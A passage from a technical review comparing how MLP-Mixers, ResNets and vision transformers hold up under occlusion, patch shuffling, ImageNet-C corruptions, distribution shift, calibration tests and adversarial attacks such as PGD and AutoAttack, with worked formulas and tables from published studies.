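With the smaller masks, ResMLP kept 73% of its original accuracy, the ResNet 71% and the ViT 78%. ResMLP thus behaved much more like the ResNet than like the ViT. But the smaller masks cover at most an eighth of the image in two large blocks, a much milder change than a hundred scattered holes. The three networks were also trained with different recipes, and the ViT's high clean accuracy suggests pre-training on ImageNet-21k.

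A Mixer has no direct way to ignore hidden patches. In the first block, a black patch contributes a constant c to each channel, so a token-mixing unit receives

$$h=\sum_{j\,\text{visible}}w_jx_j+c\sum_{j\,\text{hidden}}w_j$$

A Mixer's token-mixing weights stay the same however many patches are missing. As more patches are hidden, the visible ones contribute less to each weighted sum, and the hidden ones add an offset that rarely occurred in training. A ViT recomputes its attention weights for each image, and in Naseer and colleagues' attention maps, deeper layers concentrate on the visible regions. With similar training, a Mixer should therefore tolerate heavy occlusion less well than a ViT. The ResMLP results fit this prediction but are too limited to confirm it.

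### Does a network that survives shuffling ignore shape?

A network that recognises a dog from shuffled patches may be coping well with lost information, or it may never have used the arrangement of the patches. Naseer and colleagues treat tolerance to shuffling as a strength and attribute it to the flexibility of attention, but Qin and colleagues see it as a weakness because the network confidently classifies images that people often can't recognise.

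Qin and colleagues tested their view by training a ViT-B/16 only on shuffled images. Its accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs was 79.1%, five points below the ordinary model, so features that survive shuffling are enough for most of the task. But on drawings, cartoons and other renditions of the same classes, its accuracy was 17 points below the ordinary model. They then trained ViTs to make low-confidence predictions on shuffled images. Accuracy on those images dropped almost to chance, with no loss on normal photographs. This suggests that ViTs don't need to rely on features that survive shuffling to classify normal photographs, although they can use them.

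One of Naseer and colleagues' own results supports this reading. When they trained DeiT on images with misleading textures, which forces a network to rely more on shape, it lost its advantage over a CNN on shuffled images.

Still, tolerance to shuffling doesn't prove indifference to shape. People perceive global shape, yet they kept 76% of their accuracy in Burgert and colleagues' test. The pieces in that test were fairly large, and participants chose among only 16 categories, which may explain why they did better than Qin and colleagues' description of shuffled images as unrecognisable would suggest.

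Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used a more direct test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show a different object in each image, such as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network gets a pair right only if it classifies both images correctly. With nine categories, guessing succeeds on 1 in 81 pairs, or about 1.2%.

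| | Both images correct (%) |
|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 77.8 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7 |
| BagNets, CNNs that see only small regions | 1.4–5.5 |

The two ViT-B/16 models have similar ImageNet accuracy, about 75% and 76%, so the large difference between them comes from training rather than from attention or overall accuracy. Long-range mixing still seems necessary. DINOv2's score dropped sharply when Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in its middle layers to patches at most two steps away, but changed little when they allowed attention only to more distant patches.

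Token mixing connects patches across the whole image in every block, so a Mixer has the connections that such a task requires. Doshi and colleagues don't name MLP-Mixers among their model families, so it is unknown whether a Mixer learns to use those connections for shape. A low score on shuffled patches would not show that it does, because shuffling applies the token-mixing weights to the wrong patches, which could garble a Mixer's features even if it mostly relied on texture. An anagram test would be more informative, since both images have a coherent layout and the network has to use that layout to tell them apart.

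## How well do MLP-Mixers cope with corrupted and unfamiliar images?

A well-trained MLP-Mixer seems to cope with corrupted images (noisy, blurred or heavily compressed) and with familiar objects in an unfamiliar style about as well as a ResNet that has the same accuracy on clean images. Vision transformers do better than either on corrupted images. Published rankings of the three families contradict each other, mainly because a Mixer's results depend much more on the training recipe than a ResNet's do.

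### How ImageNet-C measures corruption

ImageNet-C, the standard test set from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), applies 15 synthetic corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. The corruptions belong to four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation. Four more corruptions are available for validation. Researchers should not train on the 75 test combinations of corruption and severity, because the benchmark is meant to test networks on corruptions that were not in their training data.

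The simplest score is the average accuracy over all 75 combinations. The more common one is the mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an early CNN. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, defines it as follows. If E is the top-1 error rate of network f for corruption c at severity s, then

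$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_c \mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

A lower corruption error is better, and AlexNet scores 100%. Suppose a network misclassifies 40% of images under each of two corruptions, while AlexNet misclassifies 80% under the first and 50% under the second. The network's corruption errors are 50% and 80%, although the two results would count equally in a plain average.

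A network can lower its mCE by being more accurate on all images. The 2018 version therefore adds a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error from its corruption error before dividing. By that measure, ResNets are less robust than AlexNet, even though their mCE is much lower. Comparing scores across studies also requires some caution, since *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that groups have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C.

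### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness to separate robustness from general accuracy. In the notation of *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), slightly adapted, it is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

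The function β gives the typical accuracy on shifted data for models with a given clean accuracy. The 2020 paper estimated β from the standard models in a collection of 204, and warned that for some shifts the baseline may also depend on architecture. Alongside ρ, the paper uses relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes. A method can raise ρ while lowering both clean and shifted accuracy, so a useful method has to improve both ρ and relative robustness.

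Benz and colleagues report enough figures for a small illustration. A line through their two ordinary ResNets has the slope (39.17 − 32.92) / (76.13 − 69.76) ≈ 0.98, so

$$\beta(a)=39.17+0.98\,(a-76.13)$$

| | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Predicted by the line (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76 | 32.92 | 32.9 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 39.17 | 39.2 | 0 |
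| Mixer-B/16 | 76.47 | 47.00 | 39.5 | +7.5 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 71.77 | 40.47 | 34.9 | +5.6 |
| ViT-B/16, extra data | 81.43 | 58.85 | 44.4 | +14.5 |
| ViT-L/16, extra data | 82.89 | 64.11 | 45.8 | +18.3 |
| ResNet-18, extra data | 73.29 | 37.84 | 36.4 | +1.5 |
| ResNet-50, extra data | 81.18 | 52.03 | 44.1 | +7.9 |

This only illustrates the method. A line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit doesn't show how far ordinary CNNs scatter around it. Both points are also ResNets, and the vision transformers' clean accuracy is more than five percentage points above that of the more accurate one, so comparing them with the line means extrapolating. The result for Mixer-B/16 depends least on the slope because its clean accuracy is almost the same as ResNet-50's, so it is effectively a comparison between those two networks.

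The ResNet-50 in the last row has the same architecture as the ordinary one, but pre-training on hashtagged images moved it as far above the line as Mixer-B/16, so a model's position above the line is not necessarily due to its architecture. The transformers' pre-training on ImageNet-21k may likewise explain part of their lead.

The content of the training images may matter more than their number. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness* reports that a larger training set from the same distribution does not change effective robustness, and hashtag photographs come from a different distribution than ImageNet. However, that finding concerns natural shifts and may not hold for synthetic corruptions. Network size also seems to matter, since the ResNet-18 gained only 1.5 points from the same extra data.

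Tolstikhin and colleagues trained Mixer-B/16 without extra data but with much stronger augmentation than the ordinary ResNet-50 received, so the 7.5-point difference could come from augmentation rather than token mixing.

### Three studies with different rankings

In 2021, three studies compared ResNet-50, Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C and ranked them differently:

| Average accuracy on corrupted images (%) | ResNet-50 | Mixer-B/16 | ViT-B/16 |
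|---|---|---|---|
| Benz and colleagues, public models | 39.2 | 47.0 | 58.9 |
| Morrison and colleagues, public models | 34.5 | 34.5 | 41.5 |
| RobustART, one shared recipe | 41.4 | 26.6 | 30.0 |

Morrison and colleagues report an mCE of 65.54% for both ResNet-50 and the base Mixer. The accuracies in the table are derived from this value. They left out the AlexNet normalisation and used only severities 2 and 5, so their mCE is not comparable with other published values. Their formula subtracts one error from the other and their text describes a sum, but the reported values fit the average of the two errors.

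Using severities 2 and 5 gives more weight to the most severe corruptions, which raises errors somewhat. ResNet-50's error is 4.7 points higher in Morrison and colleagues' tests than in Benz and colleagues', but the errors of the two Mixers and two vision transformers are 10 to 17 points higher. These four models also had unexpectedly low accuracy on clean images in Morrison and colleagues' tests, possibly because of wrong input normalisation. Such a mistake could reduce accuracy even more on corrupted images and could create a tie that would disappear with correct preprocessing.

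One later result counts against this explanation. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) tested a ViT-B/16 with the usual ImageNet preprocessing and with the settings that the timm library recommends for it. Its clean accuracy differed by only 0.2 points between the two.

The tie is a reasonable result for the Mixer, since its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower than ResNet-50's. Both Mixers are about four points above the prediction from a least-squares line fitted to Morrison and colleagues' four CNNs. DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer with nearly the same clean accuracy as the base Mixer, is about ten points above it. Once clean accuracy is taken into account, the transformer therefore ranks first, the Mixers second and the CNNs last, as in Benz and colleagues' results. Morrison and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are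 "inherently more robust", but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from public models with different training recipes.

*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) contradicts the other two studies. It ranks CNNs above transformers and transformers above Mixers on natural corruptions when all train with the same recipe. CNNs took the top five places on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-P measures how often the predicted label changes during a sequence of gradually changing images.

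Tang and colleagues define their ImageNet-C score as 1 − mCE, but the values they report look like average accuracies. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% in Benz and colleagues' tests, which would give a score of about 23 rather than the 41.4 they report.

RobustART's Mixer-B/16 had a clean accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. Corruption lowered accuracy by almost the same amount in all three networks, with drops of 34.9 points for ResNet-50, 36.0 for the Mixer and 36.7 for the transformer. If corrupted accuracy rises by about one point for each point of clean accuracy, as it does for Benz and colleagues' ResNets, the Mixer is only about one point below the level expected from ResNet-50's results. If it rises faster, the Mixer would be above that level. RobustART's ranking therefore mostly reflects clean accuracy, and the training recipe is a likely cause of the Mixer's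 low score.

### Does undertraining explain the reversal?

Tang and colleagues also changed the recipe one technique at a time. The table gives the scores that they report for the three networks.

| ImageNet-C score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared recipe | 41.4 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| With AugMix | 44.3 | | 40.3 |
| With dropout | | 40.5 | |
| With ImageNet-21k pre-training | 42.7 | 50.2 | |
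| With adversarial images as half of each batch | | 42.3 | 38.4 |
| With a recipe tuned for transformers | | 41.5 | |

AugMix, which blends several randomly distorted versions of a training image, raised the Mixer's score by 13.7 points and ResNet-50's by 2.9, shrinking the gap between them from 14.8 to 4.0 points. Training therefore explains most of the Mixer's deficit, though ResNet-50 still scored higher in this experiment.

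The transformer's results follow the same pattern. With a recipe tuned for transformers, ViT-B/16 reached 75.1% on clean images and 41.5% on corrupted ones, almost the same as ResNet-50. With ImageNet-21k pre-training, it scored well above ResNet-50.

The Mixer also improved when half of its training images contained small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Its clean accuracy rose by 5.7 points and its score on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C rose by 11.7, so higher clean accuracy probably accounts for only part of the gain on corrupted images.

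Yet "undertraining" is a slightly misleading name for the problem, because Mixers can overfit their training images. In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) trained all three families on ImageNet with only basic image preprocessing. Mixer-B/16 reached the lowest training loss (0.45, compared with 0.65 for ViT-B/16 and 0.86 for ResNet-152), but its clean accuracy was only 66.4%.

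Switching from light to strong augmentation raised the Mixer's clean accuracy by about ten points, to 76.5%, but raised ResNet-152's only from 78.5% to 78.8%. This supports the suspicion that RobustART's recipe, which also used light augmentation, favoured CNNs.

### A comparison without strong augmentation

Chen and colleagues found another way to prevent this overfitting. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss L. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

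$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

Here ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood, not effective robustness. At each step, SAM first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and computes the gradient there. It then uses that gradient to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation needed for each update.

SAM made the largest difference to the Mixer. The steepest curvature of its loss fell from 1,644 to 22.5, so small changes to its weights no longer raised the loss as sharply. ResNet-152 started at only 180. The accuracies changed as follows:

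| Accuracy (%) | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, SAM | ImageNet-C, ordinary training | ImageNet-C, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6 | 79.9 | 46.6 | 56.5 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 66.4 | 77.4 | 33.8 | 48.8 |

These ImageNet-C scores average 19 corruptions instead of 15, so they are not directly comparable with those of Benz and colleagues.

Training with SAM allows the three families to be compared at similar clean accuracies without extra data or strong augmentation. Chen and colleagues trained six ResNets this way, reaching clean accuracies of 76.7% to 81.1%. On ImageNet-C, Mixer-B/16 scores only 0.7 points higher than a line fitted to these ResNets would predict from its clean accuracy, while ViT-B/16 scores 3.9 points higher. The transformer thus keeps a moderate advantage, but the Mixer's 7.5-point lead in Benz and colleagues' results nearly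 disappears, which suggests that the lead came mostly from augmentation.

The fit still relies on one trained network per architecture, and SAM may suit some architectures better than others. A difference of 0.7 points is too small to interpret.

Smaller patches improved the Mixer's accuracy on clean images but barely improved it on corrupted ones. Reducing the patch size from 16 pixels (Mixer-B/16) to 8 (Mixer-B/8) raised accuracy by 1.6 points on clean images and 0.1 points on corrupted ones. Vision transformers improved on both, with the same change raising the small ViT's accuracy by 3.2 points on clean images and 2.6 on corrupted ones. Smaller patches may help the Mixer less on corrupted images because they require it to learn many more position-specific weights, but Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

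### New photographs, drawings and sketches

Synthetic corruptions leave the photograph's subject and style unchanged. Other test sets contain new images:

- ImageNet-V2 is a new set of photographs, whose makers closely followed the original ImageNet procedure.
- ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of ImageNet classes.
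- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

Chen and colleagues tested their networks on the first two sets. The table shows the results with SAM.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 64.6 | 23.3 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 77.4 | 63.9 | 24.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.3 | 67.3 | 25.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.9 | 67.5 | 26.4 |

Mixer-B/16 scores 1.4 points below a line through the six ResNets' scores on ImageNet-V2 and 0.6 points above it on ImageNet-R. ViT-B/16 is slightly below the line on both, so the advantage it has on corrupted images does not extend to new photographs or renditions. Without SAM, the Mixer scored 50.8% on ImageNet-V2 and 14.5% on ImageNet-R.

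In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai and colleagues compared a small DeiT with a ResNet-50 of almost equal size and clean accuracy. The transformer did better on unfamiliar images, and they attribute this to its attention-like architecture, since other changes to the training setup had little effect. The Mixer has no attention, and when trained with SAM it lacks the transformer's advantage on ImageNet-C. That fits their explanation for corruptions, but not for ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-R, where ViT-B/16 has no advantage.

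Networks without attention can also be robust. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that redesigned CNNs can outperform transformers on unfamiliar images. Pinto and colleagues object that Bai and colleagues weakened DeiT by shortening its training and removing augmentation. Pinto and colleagues compared public models, most of them pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and left each family's training recipe unchanged. ConvNeXt-XL, a CNN, had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and Sketch. It was also the most accurate on clean images, so its lead doesn't show that convolution makes a network more robust. The comparison didn't include a Mixer, so its Sketch results aren't evidence about Mixers.

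### Why ImageNet-A favours networks unlike ResNet-50

The makers of ImageNet-A collected photographs of ImageNet classes, removed those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and kept clear images from the rest. For another network M, accuracy on the set is therefore roughly

$$P(M\ \text{right}\mid \text{ResNet-50 wrong})=1-\frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{P(\text{ResNet-50 wrong})}$$

Suppose that ResNet-50 and M each misclassify 300 of 1,000 candidate photographs, and that 240 of these errors are the same. Both are equally accurate on the full collection, but on the 300 photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies, ResNet-50 scores 0% and M scores 20%. If the test set instead contained the 300 photographs that M misclassifies, M would score 0% and ResNet-50 would score 20%. A network can therefore score higher on ImageNet-A because its errors differ from ResNet-50's, even if it makes just as many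 overall.

In RobustART, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.1% on ImageNet-A and Mixer-B/16 scored 2.7%, even though the Mixer was nearly 14 points less accurate on clean images. This is weak evidence that the Mixer handles difficult photographs better, because ImageNet-A's images were chosen from those that an earlier ResNet-50 misclassified. The selection doesn't affect all CNNs equally, since ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet-50, came second among RobustART's 49 architectures.

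The supplement to *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* calls comparisons between ResNets and other architectures on ImageNet-A unfair. It also shows that the selection effect is sensitive to preprocessing. When Pinto and colleagues switched the smallest BiT, a ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, to its recommended preprocessing, its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 11.0% to 26.9%. (Their text gives 39.0%, which is the model's ImageNet-R accuracy in their table.) ViT-B/16 went from 24.2% to 23.3%, so the transformer's clear lead became a small deficit without any change to either network's weights.

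### Do Mixers know when they are likely to be wrong?

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 70%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin B:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_i\frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_i)-\mathrm{confidence}(B_i)\big|$$

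For example, suppose a network is 90% confident on 600 images and right on 85% of them, and 50% confident on another 400 and right on 40% of those. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families, including Mixers pre-trained on large labelled datasets. Mixers and vision transformers were among the best calibrated, and their calibration worsened more slowly than that of other families as the corruptions in ImageNet-C became more severe. The families' calibration ranking was largely the same on ImageNet-V2, -R and -A.

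A network may be poorly calibrated partly because it is too confident, or not confident enough, on all images. Minderer and colleagues corrected for this with temperature scaling, which rescales all class scores by one number and leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Mixers and transformers were still better calibrated than BiT at a given accuracy.

Pre-training data didn't explain that advantage. When Minderer and colleagues increased BiT's pre-training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its calibration error after temperature scaling hardly changed. They speculate that the weaker spatial priors of Mixers and transformers are partly responsible.

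The calibration advantage that Minderer and colleagues found may be over older CNNs rather than over convolution itself. In Pinto and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-R, ConvNeXt-B, a newer CNN, had an expected calibration error of 2.6%, compared with 5.2% for ViT-B/16 and 12–16% for the older BiT CNNs. Swin-L, a transformer, had the lowest error at 2.1%. BiT's high errors partly reflect its preprocessing, but ConvNeXt's result shows that a CNN can be as well calibrated as many transformers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cites Minderer and colleagues' results for Mixers but notes that findings on calibration conflict.

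Minderer and colleagues show that the number of bins used to compute ECE can determine whether more accurate models appear better or worse calibrated. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that a network is less confident when it is wrong. On ImageNet-R, Pinto and colleagues found several models with low calibration errors that tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

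Minderer and colleagues' 2021 study appears to be the latest large comparison of calibration under distribution shift that includes MLP-Mixers. Recent work usually tests other networks. For example, *TrustMix* (2026), which proposes a method for keeping models calibrated on unfamiliar data, uses ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 for its ImageNet-C experiments.

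## How easily do adversarial perturbations fool MLP-Mixers?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, invisible to a person, that an attacker computes to make a particular network misclassify the image. Under the weakest attacks, an MLP-Mixer keeps more of its accuracy than a ResNet-50 and about as much as a vision transformer. But these attacks change each pixel by less than one brightness level, and slightly stronger ones fool all three networks almost every time.

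### How an attack works

Let x be an image with values between 0 and 1, y its class and δ the perturbation. The budget ε usually limits the change to any single value, and the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

where L is the network's loss, which is high when the correct class gets a low probability. Researchers often give budgets as multiples of 1/255, because ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

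Tiny changes to each value can have a large effect because the attacker changes all 150,528 values at once. Suppose the gap between two classes' scores depends on each value with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by 0.3/255 in the harmful direction reduces the gap by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.3/255 ≈ 1.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically alter the gap by less than 0.005.

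Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds harmful directions from the network's gradients. It is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the weights. It works as follows:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every value in the image, which shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
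4. Move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually 20 to 40 times.

In the notation of Shao and colleagues, slightly adapted, each repetition computes

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x_0,\epsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the version with a single step.

If PGD finds a perturbation that fools the network, the network is vulnerable on that image, but if it finds none, the network may be robust there or the search may have failed. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) notes that standard PGD can overestimate robustness when a network's gradients are uninformative.

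AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining four attacks. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically and use different losses. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The attack in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) succeeded on more images than AutoAttack for every robust model the paper tested.

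### Three equally accurate networks under PGD

Benz and colleagues attacked their three matched models with 20-step PGD. The success rates in the right half of the table are corrected for errors the models made before the attack, so they show how many correct answers the attack changed to wrong ones.

| Budget (multiples of 1/255) | ViT-B/16, reported (%) | Mixer-B/16, reported (%) | ResNet-50, reported (%) | ViT-B/16, corrected (%) | Mixer-B/16, corrected (%) | ResNet-50, corrected (%) |
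|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14.4 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 35.8 | 17 | 18 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 63.4 | 86.3 | 63 | 58 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 87.1 | 82.0 | 97.9 | 85 | 79 | 98 |
| 1 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 96 | 96 | 99 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

At 0.3/255, the Mixer is slightly more robust than the transformer, and both are clearly more robust than ResNet-50. The correction changes little at this budget, but at 0.1/255 it widens the gap between the Mixer and ResNet-50 from 6 to 13 points.

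Benz and colleagues observe that patch-based models can be less robust than CNNs when the perturbation is very small, and give Mixer-L/16 as an example. The correction also removes this apparent exception. At 0.1/255, PGD's reported success rate is 41.1% for Mixer-L/16 and 35.8% for ResNet-50, but Mixer-L/16 misclassifies 20% of the images without any attack. Among images that each network classified correctly before the attack, PGD fools Mixer-L/16 on about 26% and ResNet-50 on about 31%.

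If we interpolate between the budgets in the table, PGD fools ResNet-50 with a budget of about 0.2/255 as often as it fools Mixer-B/16 with 0.3/255, so an attacker needs roughly one and a half times the budget against the Mixer.

Benz and colleagues repeated the attack on the ImageNet validation set and compared robustness class by class. The transformers and Mixers were more robust than the CNNs in over 945 of the 1,000 classes.

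FGSM alone would make the Mixer look more robust than it is. At 3/255, FGSM fools Mixer-B/16 on 78.0% of images, compared with 91.0% for the transformer and 93.9% for ResNet-50, while PGD fools all three on at least 99.5%. Similarly, in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025), a Mixer on CIFAR-10 still classified 21.8% of images correctly under FGSM at 8/255, but only 0.03% under PGD.

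### Minimum perturbations and query-based attacks

Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of working within a fixed budget. They usually measure its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Benz and colleagues used two white-box attacks of this kind, C&W and DeepFool.

They also tried two query-based attacks, in which the attacker can only submit images and observe the results. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label. It starts with a perturbation that already fools the model and gradually shrinks it. The Bandits attack estimates useful perturbation directions from many queries. In this test, it was limited to perturbations of length at most 5 and at most 10,000 queries per image.

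| | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, average length | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.371 |
| DeepFool, average length | 0.308 | 0.339 | 0.287 |
| Boundary Attack, average length | 3.980 (extra data) | 1.968 | 1.740 |
| Bandits, success rate | 91% (extra data) | 41% | 94% |
| Bandits, average queries when successful | 1,307 (extra data) | 1,748 | 743 |

The Mixer's advantage over ResNet-50 is smaller under DeepFool and C&W than under PGD. DeepFool needs perturbations 18% longer to fool the Mixer than to fool ResNet-50, and C&W needs almost the same length for both. The DeepFool perturbation for the Mixer has a length of 0.339, which would change each value in an image by only about 0.22/255 if spread evenly.

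The query-based attacks used only 100 images each, and only the Mixer and ResNet-50 are matched in those tests. Bandits' 41% success rate against Mixer-B/16 is hard to interpret. Bandits succeeded on 87% of images against Mixer-L/16, and the Boundary Attack fooled Mixer-B/16 with perturbations that averaged less than half the length Bandits allowed. Bandits therefore probably missed perturbations that exist, which would make Mixer-B/16 harder to attack with Bandits but not robust.

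### Results with AutoAttack

PGD results alone don't show whether the Mixer is more robust than a CNN or only harder for PGD to attack. Shao and colleagues tested public models with both PGD and AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images. They report robust accuracy, so higher is better. A perturbation budget of 0.001 is about 0.26/255.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.01 |
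|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 trained with SAM | 76.7 | 63.4 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 0.1 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 41.9 | 34.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The network listed as ResNet-50 is probably the closely related ResNeXt-50, judging by its full label in the paper and its clean accuracy.

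The Mixer's advantage over CNNs remains under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. At a perturbation budget of 0.001, it keeps 47% of its clean accuracy, compared with 19% for ConvNeXt-S and 17% for ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-S had looked as robust as the Mixer under PGD. Swin-S, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, drops even further, from 40.0% under PGD to 7.9% under AutoAttack. The Mixer has no self-attention and does much better than Swin-S, so self-attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness at this budget.

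The size of the correction for ConvNeXt-S is slightly uncertain. A table from the paper's frequency experiments lists 15.9% for ConvNeXt-S and 34.5% for the Mixer as PGD results, but elsewhere the paper reports these figures as AutoAttack results.

The evidence that vision transformers and the Mixer differ in robustness is weak. Shao and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust, and their ViT-B/16 is 5.3 points ahead at a perturbation size of 0.001, but they tested only 1,000 images and one trained network of each kind. In Benz and colleagues' tests, the Mixer did slightly better than an equally accurate transformer. Training makes a larger difference than the choice between these two architectures. The ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is 20 points more robust than the ordinary one.

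### What are these differences worth in practice?

The differences are large only at perturbation budgets too small for an ordinary image file to store. Such a file stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a change of 0.3 is lost to rounding when the image is saved. An attack this small works only if the attacker can pass unrounded values directly to the network.

The smallest pixel change that is preserved when an image is saved is 1/255. With changes limited to that size, PGD fools Mixer-B/16 on 96% of the images that the model had classified correctly, compared with 99% for ResNet-50. Standard tests allow larger changes, typically 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to almost zero.

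Mixers trained on CIFAR-10 withstand slightly larger perturbations, probably because 32 by 32 pixel images have fewer values for an attacker to change. In *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning* (2024), the accuracy of an eight-block Mixer fell from 79.0% to 40.6% under PGD at 1/255, to 12.8% at 2/255 and to 0.01% at 8/255.

The Mixer's advantage is therefore evidence that it learns a different function from a CNN, but the advantage offers no meaningful protection against adversarial attacks.

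### Does label smoothing make a Mixer robust?

Label smoothing, a common training technique, appears to protect Mixers against adversarial perturbations. In ordinary training, the target probability for the correct class is 1. With K classes and smoothing factor α, label smoothing changes the target to 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for every other class. Tang and colleagues report that it raised Mixer-B/16's robustness under PGD at 2/255 from 0.2% to 8.3%, and they recommend it for Mixers.

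An experiment on a CNN gives reason for doubt. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a CNN on CIFAR-10 with a very high smoothing factor of 0.9 and attacked it at 8/255. They compared it with a network that had learned from attacked images:

| Accuracy (%) | Label smoothing | Training on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.7 | 86.8 |
| FGSM | 67.2 | 56.9 |
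| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8 | 51.2 |
| One of AutoAttack's improved PGD versions | 6.9 | 49.4 |
| PGD with more varied starting points | 0.2 | 49.1 |

The smoothed network looks more robust under FGSM and PGD but fails under the stronger attacks. Even the FGSM and PGD results give reason for doubt, because 20-step PGD fools fewer images than single-step FGSM, and an attack with more steps should normally fool more.

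Label smoothing can mislead PGD because it limits the gap between class scores. If the network matches its smoothed targets exactly, the correct class's score exceeds every other score by

$$m=\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

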